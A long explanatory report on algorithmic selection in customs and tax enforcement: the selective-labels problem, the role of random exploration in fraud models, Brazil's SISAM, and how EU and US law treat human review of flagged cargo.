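The profile identifies 50% more passengers with undeclared material than the officers do, but it still misses about four in five of those carrying it. It would be reasonable to use the profile to choose whom to screen first, but not to assume that everyone else is safe.

The comparison with officers is also indirect. The officers' figure of 1.3 came from a separate survey, in which more passengers had undeclared material than on this flight. Lane and colleagues assumed the officers would have done equally well here. The researchers also chose a flight with many past seizures, and nobody used the models to select passengers in practice. In a direct trial, officers and a model would each choose passengers from the same flight, and staff would then screen everyone.

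Age, occupation and reason for visiting mattered much more to the predictions than citizenship or sex. An agency worried about discrimination could test how much accuracy a model loses without citizenship and sex, and would have little reason to use them if the loss were small.

### Why officials won in one place and lost in another

One likely reason is that Lane and colleagues knew which passengers had broken the rules, but the designers of Senegal's audit score did not know which firms had evaded tax. A second experiment in Senegal supports this explanation. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied a census of more than 41,600 properties in the capital, Dakar. Officials estimated each property's value for tax purposes in some neighbourhoods, and an algorithm did so in others, using features that officials had recorded and satellite images.

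Here the algorithm did better than the officials, reducing the average gap between the taxed value and the market value by 45 per cent. A version that used no information from officials did better still, reducing the gap by 56 per cent, because officials had entered some features wrongly. The researchers had calibrated the algorithms on 4,916 valuations by certified assessors, and they cite this kind of evidence as a difference from the audit experiment.

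| Task | Evidence used to build the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms to audit in Senegal | No direct measure of evasion | Inspectors' choices found more |
| Valuing property in Dakar | 4,916 professional valuations | Algorithm was more accurate |
| Choosing passengers in Sydney | Full screening of 3,361 passengers | Profiles did better in a simulation |

Three cases cannot show that the evidence made the difference, because the tasks also differ in other ways. A property's location and size reveal much about its value, while a firm that evades tax tries to keep its records consistent. Cargo smuggling is closer to tax evasion, because a smuggler can copy an ordinary importer's declaration. However, the smuggler cannot easily know what ordinary scans look like to the software.

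Private information probably matters too. An experienced tax inspector may know which firms have expensive offices or nervous accountants. The audit results are consistent with inspectors using such knowledge but do not isolate its effect. Officials in Dakar seem to have had less of it. When Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of properties in a setting where nobody could bribe them, they still undervalued the expensive ones. They also valued the same property 31 per cent lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. On the cheapest fifth of properties, however, officials kept some advantages over the algorithm, such as being less likely to set a value too high.

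Customs inspectors may fall between these groups. In Madagascar, only 38 per cent said they knew which firms were likely to commit fraud. The others may not have known, which better information would fix, or they may have been reluctant to name firms they protect. A border agency that wants officers to keep their discretion because of what they know should ask them to record their reasons before a search, then compare those reasons with what the search finds.

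Incentives are the hardest part to compare. The photograph test is good evidence that the low property values in Dakar came from ignorance rather than collusion, while the assignment records are good evidence of collusion in Toamasina. In the Senegal audits, the score may not have reduced corruption because there was little corruption in the choice of firms, or because bribery happened during the audit, after the score had been used to choose firms. In Sydney, a passenger with a forgotten apple has little reason to bribe anybody, but Lane and colleagues did not study the officers' motives.

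Good predictions may also not change what officials do. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary draft, evaluated two algorithms in an inspections department. Both predicted substantially better than the inspectors, but the inspectors overrode the recommendations, and decisions did not improve. The overrides did not serve the department's other goals either. IGC describes a different obstacle in an Indian state, where a model accurately identified firms that existed only on paper, but officials could not always prove a violation in law.

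A customs service could test several of these explanations together. Officers and software would each choose containers, and the service would mix the two lists and assign the containers at random to inspectors who did not know which list each came from. For half of the containers on each list, the service would tell inspectors why they were chosen. If inspectors still found more on the officers' list, the officers would have chosen better. If giving reasons led to more finds, part of the problem would have been that the software gave scores without reasons.

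Such a trial would have to be large, because finds are rare. The service would need about 1,140 inspections from each list to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 2 per cent and one of 4 per cent. At 20 inspections a day, the trial would take nearly four months, and a test of whether reasons help one list more than the other would take much longer.

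## Customs selection systems that learn only from what is inspected

Lane and colleagues could compare officers with statistical profiles because staff in Sydney had screened everyone on the flight. A customs service usually has results only for the declarations that somebody chose to inspect. If it trains software on those results and then uses the software to choose the next inspections, those choices determine what the software can learn. If the software gives low scores to a trade in which fraud is common, officers leave that trade alone, no fraud comes to light, and the new data contain no evidence for scoring it higher in the next version.

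### Errors that leave no record

A *label* is the known answer for a training case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Researchers use the term *selective labels* when earlier decisions determine which answers people can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can see whether a released defendant turns up for trial, but not what a detained defendant would have done.

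Unlike a court, which finds out about people it wrongly released, a customs service seldom finds out about cargo it wrongly cleared. It does find out about cargo it inspected unnecessarily.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the rule formally. A decision-maker computes a score f(X) from the recorded facts X, selects the case if the score reaches a threshold τ, and observes the outcome Y only for selected cases. The paper describes training on those cases alone as naive. A prediction is "performative" if it changes what it predicts, as when smugglers leave a route because officers search it.

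One standard correction gives extra weight to inspected cases that resemble uninspected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such methods often fail here, even when the data contain everything that influenced the selection. Weighting cannot help with a kind of cargo that nobody has ever opened. They propose filling some gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree. For customs, that could mean treating cargo that officers always clear as innocent, which is risky if smugglers know which cargo that is.

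Officers create a further difficulty by acting on things that aren't in the data, such as a driver's manner. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers for this situation. To get a single answer, it assumes that selection was as good as random among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. Random checks satisfy both assumptions by design.

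### Three countries that inspected almost everything

To test a selection method properly, researchers need to know what was in the cargo that the method would have let through. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses such data from three African countries that inspected nearly all of their imports. The paper first appeared in 2020 under the title *Take a Chance*. It calls the countries M, N and T for confidentiality, and its data cover four years of imports for M and five each for N and T.

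The underlying fraud model, DATE, combines decision trees with a neural network. For each declaration, it predicts the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would raise. The researchers trained it on one month of inspection results and then simulated the following years. Each week, the selection method chose declarations to inspect, the simulation revealed the results for only those declarations, and the researchers retrained the model. The inspection rate fell from 100 per cent to 10 per cent over the first weeks and stayed there.

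Kim and colleagues compared two rules. Under the first, the service inspects the declarations that DATE scores highest, which they call *exploitation*. Under the second, the service uses DATE to choose 90 per cent of its inspections and reserves the other 10 per cent for *exploration*, inspecting declarations mainly to learn from them. In the simplest version, it picks these at random. Since the service inspects a tenth of imports, exploration covers 1 per cent of all declarations.

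The more sophisticated versions use *active learning*, in which a program chooses the cases it would learn most from. BADGE chooses declarations whose inspection results would change the model considerably, and spreads its choices over different kinds of goods and importers. The researchers' own version, bATE, also favours high expected duty and uncertain cases. Its uncertainty weight is 1 − 1.8|p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of fraud, so the weight is 1 when p is 50 per cent and 0.1 when p is 0 or 100 per cent. A further version, gATE, switches to random choices when the model does badly on recent data, because that could mean importers have worked out how to fool it.

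The table shows the extra duty each method collected, as a share of what a perfect selection of the same size would have collected. The last column comes from 100,000 artificial declarations.

| | Country M | Country N | Country T | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of declarations with fraud | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Random choices only | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| DATE only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% | 30.3% |
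| 90% DATE, 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% | 29.1% |
| 90% DATE, 10% bATE | 61.3% | 84.6% | 57.6% | 29.2% |

In M and N, exploration made almost no difference, and on the artificial data it lowered performance by about one percentage point. In T, it prevented a collapse. Without it, DATE ended up little better than random choice, even though its training data kept growing. Random exploration did nearly as well as the more sophisticated methods, and Kim and colleagues advise customs services to start with a simple method.

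DATE failed in T because it kept selecting the same firms. Without exploration, it selected just 1,392 of the country's roughly 133,000 importers for about 411,000 inspections. Meanwhile trade changed, and a country that had supplied little of one commodity became its main source. One importer filed 59 declarations between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated service inspected none. Exploration then selected a fraudulent declaration from this importer, and DATE caught the importer's later frauds, whereas it caught none of them in the simulation without exploration.

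The fraud rates that Kim and colleagues report for T imply that the mixed rule found about 114,500 frauds over the whole period, compared with 48,400 for DATE alone. The mixed rule also collected more than three times as much extra duty. Its exploratory inspections brought in less than $200 each on average, against about $1,400 for those DATE chose under the same rule, so most of the gain came from what DATE learned.

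The same figures show how exploratory inspections can measure the fraud a service misses. Even under the mixed rule, roughly 220,000 frauds got through, about 6 per cent of uninspected declarations. The fraud rate among exploratory inspections was 5.8 per cent, so a service without complete records could have used it to estimate the missed fraud fairly well. Such an estimate is guaranteed to be reliable only if the exploratory inspections are chosen at random.

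These results come from a simulation in which importers could not react to the new rule. The labels also show only what inspectors recorded, and Madagascar's inspectors left much undervaluation uncorrected. A customs service that inspects 2 per cent of imports would have far fewer exploratory inspections to learn from. Finally, the fraud was common, whereas one container in 1,000 at the invented port holds contraband, so exploration there would seldom find any.

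### When smuggling changes route

A small example shows how a model can get stuck. A port receives 5,000 containers a month on each of two routes, A and B, and can open 500 in total. Its model uses only the route to assess risk. From past inspections, it estimates that 4 per cent of containers on A and 0.1 per cent on B hold contraband, so it selects all 500 containers from A. Officers find 20 loads of contraband a month.

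Smugglers then move most of their business to B. Contraband falls to 1 per cent of containers on A and rises to 3.1 per cent on B. The port now finds five loads a month, down from 20. The model lowers its estimate for A to 1 per cent, but its estimate for B is still 0.1 per cent because nobody has opened any containers there, so it keeps choosing A indefinitely. Managers may even conclude from the drop in finds that their inspections have scared smugglers off.

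Suppose the port had instead reserved 50 of its 500 openings for random checks, 25 on each route.

| | Loads on A | Loads on B | Found with no random checks | Found with 50 random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 200 | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| After the move, model still choosing A | 50 | 155 | 5 | 5.5 |
| After the model switches to B | 50 | 155 | – | 15 |

Before the move, the random checks reduced the port's finds by one load a month, or a twentieth. Afterwards, they have a 54 per cent chance of finding a load on B in the first month and a 91 per cent chance within three. One find could be chance, since 75 checks on B would have a 7 per cent chance of finding something even at the old rate. Two finds would be very hard to explain by chance, and the port has about a two in three chance of making them within three months. Once the model switches, the port finds ten more loads a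 month than it would have without random checks, so each month after the switch makes up for the loads missed during ten months of checking.

The switch also depends on how the model weights old data. If it averages the new results with thousands of old inspections on B, a few finds will hardly change its estimate, so the port has to give recent results more weight or let a person overrule the model.

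American trade enforcement faces a version of this problem. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) describes a planned "detective border", software that would compare shipments with routing histories, firms' production capacity and X-ray images. It would target Chinese goods that exporters send through third countries to avoid tariffs. A supply-chain firm estimated their value at about $75 billion in a year, but much of the shift in trade may be legitimate, because companies have also moved factories. Enforcement cases often take years to build, so trade may move to a new route before labels from the old one are available to train a model.

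### How much to explore

The best share of exploration differs between countries. In the simulations, it was 1 per cent in country M and 30 per cent in country T. Kim and colleagues could find those shares because they had complete records. A service that has stopped inspecting everything lacks such records, so it cannot find its own best share in the same way.

In *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tried to set the share of inspections used for exploration automatically, and added a fourth African country to the simulations. Their program, ADAPT, measures how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. A larger difference gives a higher value for the share. Within a range around that value, the program favours shares that have recently yielded more frauds per inspection. The simulations again showed that each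 country needed a different amount of exploration.

ADAPT's first signal comes from the declarations. In the two-route example, smugglers on B could copy honest importers' paperwork, and the declarations would then look almost the same before and after the move. Port officials who relied on ADAPT would still want a minimum share of random checks that the program could not reduce.

Insurers face the same trade-off. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer who always investigates the most suspicious claims may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. An insurer who picks claims purely at random does learn the pattern but catches little fraud, especially when fraud is rare. The paper proposes a compromise that favours suspicious claims but leaves the choice partly to chance.

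### Random checks and officers' own choices

An officer's hunch may expose the gap on route B sooner than random checks do. Suppose an officer hears something about one importer, opens ten of its containers and finds contraband in three. Customs officials now know that contraband is coming in on route B, but they cannot tell how much. The officer chose those ten containers for a reason, so their 30 per cent rate cannot be applied to the other 4,990.

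Two finds in 75 random checks give an estimated rate of 2.7 per cent, or about 133 loads a month on B. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions. But it is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 16 to 465 loads a month.

Random checks can give containers different chances of being opened. A port could open one container in 200 on a quiet route and one in 50 on a risky one. Each find would then count as 200 in the estimate if it came from the quiet route and as 50 if it came from the risky one. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the port knows the chances and none is zero.

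The estimates are weak for rare contraband. If the invented port opened 950 random unflagged containers and found nothing, it could rule out only that more than about 300 loads were getting through, when the true number is 10. Random openings work much better for undervaluation and misdescribed goods than for cocaine. For cocaine, a port could have officers read a random sample of unflagged scans, which costs far less per container, and test the officers with inserted images of contraband. This would still miss anything that does not show on a scan.

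Officers must also inspect the randomly selected containers properly. Senegal's tax inspectors were less likely to carry out audits they had not chosen themselves, and customs officers may rush an inspection if they know the container was selected at random. A port could avoid this by not telling officers which containers were selected that way.

### SISAM in Brazil

Brazil has used its customs selection system, SISAM, since 2014, according to *El uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en la fiscalización tributaria* (Cunha, Stamile and Grupenmacher), an article on the system's opacity. *Inteligência Artificial no Sistema de Seleção Aduaneira por Aprendizado de Máquina* (Jambeiro Filho) says the system is used in all of the country's customs units. *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies* (Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero, 2024) reports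 that in October 2024 SISAM was analysing every import declaration and the customs service was still extending it.

SISAM estimates the probability of about 30 kinds of error in a declaration. The most important is a wrong product code, which can change the duty. The service's systems also explain their results where possible, and officials review all of the systems' decisions. An explanation that a supplier does not normally sell the declared goods gives an officer something to check, as precise comments did for Madagascar's inspectors.

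When inspectors find an error, SISAM uses the importer's corrected declaration as a labelled example. Uninspected declarations have no label, so SISAM uses them only to learn what normal trade looks like. When it assesses an importer, it excludes that importer's own uninspected declarations. Otherwise, a firm that had used the wrong code 50 times without being checked would make that code look normal.

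SISAM does, however, use other importers' uninspected declarations. This should work well against one firm's habitual misdeclarations, but less well against mistakes or fraud common across a trade. If most importers of a product use the same wrong code and inspectors rarely check it, an importer who uses the correct code will look unusual.

More recently, the service has also begun to supply SISAM with records of penalties issued after clearance, expert reports and official rulings on product codes. These provide labels for some goods that inspectors had let through, which selective labels normally leave out. Auditors choose whom to audit, so the new labels are still selective. They also help mainly with errors that remain in the paperwork, because any drugs will be gone by the time of an audit.

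Jambeiro Filho and colleagues give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for SISAM, but they describe a small test of CLASSIF, a tool that suggests product codes to importers using a weaker version of SISAM. On ten goods chosen for their difficulty, CLASSIF gave the correct eight-digit code for six and listed the correct four-digit code for three. It failed on the last because of bad data in SISAM's knowledge base. CLASSIF uses the weaker version partly as a precaution, because a dishonest importer can rewrite a description until the tool suggests the code they want. SISAM also uses data on who is buying from whom, so it may still catch the error.

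### Watchlists without inspections

Some recent targeting research avoids selective labels by not using inspection results to find suspicious trades. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) ranks trades by how unusual they look. According to the paper, its risk scores are statistical and do not confirm that a trade is illegal, so experts have to check them.

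*Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) combines United Nations trade statistics with company records to find unusual relations between price and volume, which may indicate plastic waste traded under another name. It produces watchlists for customs and reports accuracy above 90 per cent, but the value of that figure depends on where the labels came from. If an earlier step produced them by marking unusual trades, the figure would show only that the program can reproduce those marks. A customs service would learn more by opening a random sample of shipments both on and off the watchlist.

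Such methods can point to a trade that nobody has inspected, which a model trained only on past seizures can hardly do. But unusual trade is often legitimate, so they may be most useful for suggesting where a customs service should explore.

### If officers stopped choosing

If software made all the selections, officers would still open containers, so they would keep much of their skill at searching. But without choosing which containers to open, they would lose the chance to learn whether their own suspicions were right.

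If software replaced officers' judgement, the customs service would lose a source of labels. An officer who opens a container because the seals look new creates a training example from a container the software would not have selected. Random checks could in principle supply such examples, but they are an inefficient way to find rare cases, and the officer may be following a real clue. Lithuania's DIRVA stores inspection results for retraining, so it gains such an example whenever an analyst sends a low-scoring wagon for inspection.

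The customs service would also learn less about new ways of hiding goods. If officers open only the containers the software selects, they will mostly find methods it can already detect, and only occasionally a new one in a container selected for another reason. Jambeiro Filho and colleagues write that Brazil's systems "learn from people, without trying to replace them". A service that replaced officers in selecting containers would have to get new examples from random checks, informants or other countries.

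Officers may plausibly lose skill through lack of practice, but the evidence for this at borders is indirect. None of the studies described here measured officers' choices before and after software took over. In the contest that Chen described, only image readers with more than ten years' experience did better than the software. Airport screeners in their first year depended more on a detector than experienced screeners did. These findings suggest that skill takes years to build, so recruits who never choose what to inspect may never acquire it, but they do not show that experienced officers forget what they know.

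Services also differ in how much selection skill they have to lose. Sydney's officers chose only slightly better than chance, so they had little, unlike Senegal's tax inspectors.

A port can find out which kind of officers it has by reserving some inspections for them. Of the 500 monthly openings in the two-route example, 400 might be chosen by the model, 50 at random and 50 by officers before they see the model's scores. If 4 per cent of the officers' choices held contraband, they would find about 24 loads a year. A fall to 12 would be a fairly clear warning that their skill was declining or that smugglers had changed their methods. If the officers' choices did no better than the random ones over several years, the port could give their 50 openings to the model and keep the random checks.

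## Legal rules on when a flag counts as a decision

Lithuania, India and Brazil all leave the final decision about a flagged consignment to a person, but that person may almost always agree with the software. If an officer receives 100 flagged containers and sends 98 to be opened, the agency could say that the officer made those 98 decisions, while an importer could argue that the software did. Whether the officer or the software counts as making the decision can determine whether the agency has to test the software, assess its effects or offer an appeal. European and American rules use different tests, and most of these rules protect people, not cargo.

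### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

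Article 14 requires that officers be able to reject a flag, so accepting 98 flags in 100 does not in itself breach it. A regulator could, however, read "effectively" as requiring evidence that officers notice wrong flags. The duty about awareness may achieve little unless the warnings are strong, since Skitka's students knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong directives.

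### Cocaine and hidden people

Article 14 applies only if the software is high-risk, and most cargo software probably isn't. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including some in law enforcement (point 6) and border control (point 7). Recital 59, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systems meant for administrative proceedings by customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

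The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to examples. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, expects the final version by the end of the year.

| What the software does | High-risk in the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Assesses consignments by their description, route and payment method | No |
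| Detects weapons, suspicious parcels or stolen goods | No |
| Sends a vehicle to a technical inspection because its journey took unusually long | No |
| Flags a named traveller because the journey took unusually long | Yes |
| Detects people hidden in vehicles and alerts officers | Yes |

Customs authorities in some countries also investigate crimes, and the European Commission treats them as law enforcement when they do. That alone would not make a cocaine detector high-risk, because finding objects is not one of the uses listed in point 6. Lithuania's DIRVA therefore does not seem to be high-risk as long as it looks only for undeclared goods. It probably would be if Lithuanian Customs also intended it to find people hidden in trucks.

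Article 14 would require safeguards against automation bias when an analyst searches a scan for a hidden person, but not when the analyst searches for cocaine. This distinction is a reasonable way to protect travellers and migrants, but a poor guide to where automation bias will occur. The analyst might use the same scanner and the same kind of red box in both searches, and could over-rely on the box in either.

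Having an officer review a system's alerts does not change its risk class, whether officers accept 98 per cent of the alerts or 20 per cent. The Commission classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, and treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. A provider can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but the Commission rules this out for alerts about hidden people because they lead directly to further checks.

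The Act separately bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and human review is relevant to this ban. Some customs systems use an importer's criminal record. The Commission considers that they do not breach the ban, partly because they use verifiable facts about the goods and the importer, and partly because a person reviews the result before any inspection. If that person accepts nearly every flag, the agency has to rely mainly on the use of verifiable facts to show that its system is lawful.

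EU aviation security law, which covers airport scanners, is one of the product laws for which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Lawmakers are supposed to add requirements matching those for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to these laws later, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties, which were due in August 2026, because technical standards and national supervisors were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Systems already in service are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines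 on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The regulation also weakened a duty that covers ordinary cargo software. Agencies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

### When a score is itself a decision

The test in data protection law depends on what officers actually do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The National Law Review mentions exceptions for consent and contracts. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, and a customs service would be more likely to rely on such a law.

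The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA, makes it doubtful that an agency can avoid Article 22 just by having an officer sign off. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. It argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges observed that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They feared a gap in legal protection if the score counted only as preparation.

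An officer who accepts 98 flags in 100 resembles those banks. If the flags concern named travellers, a court could treat the flag as the decision and the officer's approval as a formality. The agency could reasonably reply that a short search may not affect a traveller as seriously as losing a loan, although hours of detention might. It could also reply that the officer may have studied each scan and agreed with the flags.

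The GDPR protects living individuals, so it usually doesn't cover a flag on one company's shipment to another. It can cover a flag on a passenger's suitcase, a parcel for a private address or a sole trader's goods. It can also cover a flag on a company's container if the score uses the driver's travel history. Number plates can identify a car's owner, so the GDPR may also cover a flag that the Commission's draft treats as about a vehicle. When customs officers process personal data to detect crimes, a separate directive with a similar rule on automated decisions applies instead.

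A court would need figures like those in the invented month of Lithuanian scans. Analysts there ordered inspections for only a third of the high scores, so it would be hard to argue that they drew strongly on the flags. A low score led to release in 14,680 of 14,700 cases, which fits "almost all", but Article 22 offers no remedy there. An importer whose cargo leaves promptly has nothing to complain about, and anyone harmed by drugs in that cargo is not the person whose data the software processed.

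### Risk analysis in the customs code

The Union Customs Code, the EU's main customs law, encourages automated targeting. Article 46 allows customs authorities to carry out any controls they consider necessary, but requires them to base controls other than random checks primarily on electronic risk analysis. The Code does not require an officer to review each result. It also allows customs to release goods without verifying the declaration they have accepted, so a person does not have to look at every unflagged container.

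The Code defines a decision as an act by customs that gives a ruling on a particular case and has legal effects on the people or companies concerned. A flag that only selects a container for examination is probably not a decision. Refusing to release the goods or demanding more duty is one, and the importer can appeal it. The appeal will normally be about what officers found in the container, not why the software chose it. It therefore hardly matters under the Code how many flags an officer accepts.

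The customs reform the Commission proposed in 2023 would create a central EU data hub in which authorities could use AI for risk analysis. National officers could then receive flags from software that their service neither built nor tested. They would find it harder to learn why a flag was wrong, unless the hub also supplied reasons for its flags and collected the officers' inspection results.

### "A principal basis" in the United States

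Under a White House memo from April 2025, AI used by American federal agencies is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses qualify, including many in law enforcement, but their officials can decide that a particular use does not.

DHS, CBP's parent department, has used that power often. Its 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, classed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS usually justified these 46 exceptions by saying the AI played a supportive role. Without them, the high-impact group would have been almost twice as large.

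Critics had already objected to this reasoning when an earlier memo set a similar test. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the main one. DHS nevertheless seemed to exclude many tools because a person reviewed their output, including a CBP system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles along the border. An agent checks each detection, but the tool is meant to start a chain of events that can end in an arrest. In the EU, under the Commission's draft, surveillance towers that flag people for a border patrol are high-risk whether or not an agent checks first.

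The classification of CBP's scan algorithms is less clear. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) lists "Anomaly Detections" among the inventory's law enforcement systems but does not give its class. According to MeriTalk, CBP's 2026 request to suppliers describes AI as a supporting tool with a human in the loop. DHS has used much the same description to exclude other tools from the high-impact class, but it does not always do so. In the DHS AI Explorer, the entry for CBP's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, a tool that searches social media for security risks, is rated high-impact even though officers review the tool's output and do not use it as the sole basis for action.

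If an officer sends 98 of 100 flagged trucks to be searched, the flag is plainly an important factor in those searches. DHS could still deny that a search has a significant effect on rights, but it could not convincingly call the software only supportive. The test may also apply to cargo that the software leaves unflagged. If image readers never open those scans, the lack of a flag is the main basis for letting the cargo pass the image check, and a missed load of weapons or fentanyl could affect safety. The American definition includes safety, so this argument does not need an importer or traveller with a complaint. CBP could reply that the booth officer still decides whether to admit the vehicle.

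The minimum practices for high-impact uses are testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, fail-safes and an appeal process. Agencies had to stop any use that did not comply by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS updated its entries only in July, and that CBP then downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had published. Pilots of limited size and length are exempt from the minimum practices, so a scan algorithm that stays in testing could also avoid them.

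Excluding a tool from the rules because people review its output is circular. An agency would need to test the officers and the software together to know whether the review works, but the exclusion removes the requirement to run that test.

### Searches that need no flag

US courts are unlikely to fill these gaps, because customs officers need no warrant or suspicion for a routine border search. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed officers to remove and take apart a car's petrol tank without any specific reason to suspect the driver. Away from the border, police may need a dog's alert to justify searching a car, so a defendant can challenge the dog's reliability. At the border, a search would usually be lawful even if software had flagged a truck at random.

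Most safeguards therefore come from the White House memo and from internal rules such as DHS's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* (2025), which requires impact assessments for systems that affect civil rights or safety. These rules can be detailed and useful, but the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the stricter rules apply to that tool, and a new administration can rewrite them without Congress's approval.

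### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, he said, the policies falsely reassure governments about flawed tools. They also shift blame, since a vendor can point to the officer who had the final say, and the officer can point to the software. Green proposes that an agency show that an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the tool.

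Airport screeners dismissed true alarms, and people missed unmarked cancers in mammograms, which supports his first claim. But the same research shows that oversight works better when people search an image before seeing the marks, or when the target is easy to recognise. How well people can oversee software therefore depends on the task and the workflow, and an agency can measure it.

This answers Green's claim about ability better than his claim about legitimacy. Even if oversight can be tested, that does not justify a tool whose operators have never tested it, and none of the customs services described here publishes such a test. Green's proposal also allows for oversight that works, so the remaining disagreement is about whether an agency should have to produce evidence that it works before using the software. Requiring this could delay useful tools, and some of the evidence can come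 only from real traffic. A limited trial in which officers still read every scan would meet much of this objection.

The officer who accepts 98 flags in 100 is a good case for such a test, because the rate alone proves little. If nearly all the flags were correct, or the agency had told officers to open every container flagged for explosives, 98 per cent would be about right. At the invented port, where 1.8 per cent of flags are correct, the officers would open about 4,980 containers and dismiss only about 100 flags. The port could test them by mixing in 200 scans of containers already unloaded and found innocent, with marks placed on ordinary cargo. If officers dismissed only four of those marks, they would probably dismiss no more than about 5 per cent of obviously wrong flags in general. The port should then stop describing their review as a safeguard, and either change how they work or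 admit that the software determines which containers are inspected.

A port should also test the review of unflagged scans by inserting artificial contraband into some images, leaving them unflagged, and recording whether anyone opens them. Privacy law and customs appeals give nobody a reason to demand this test, because both require a person or company harmed by a decision. Green's public review needs no complaint, so reviewers could ask for the results before the port lets software decide which scans officers read.
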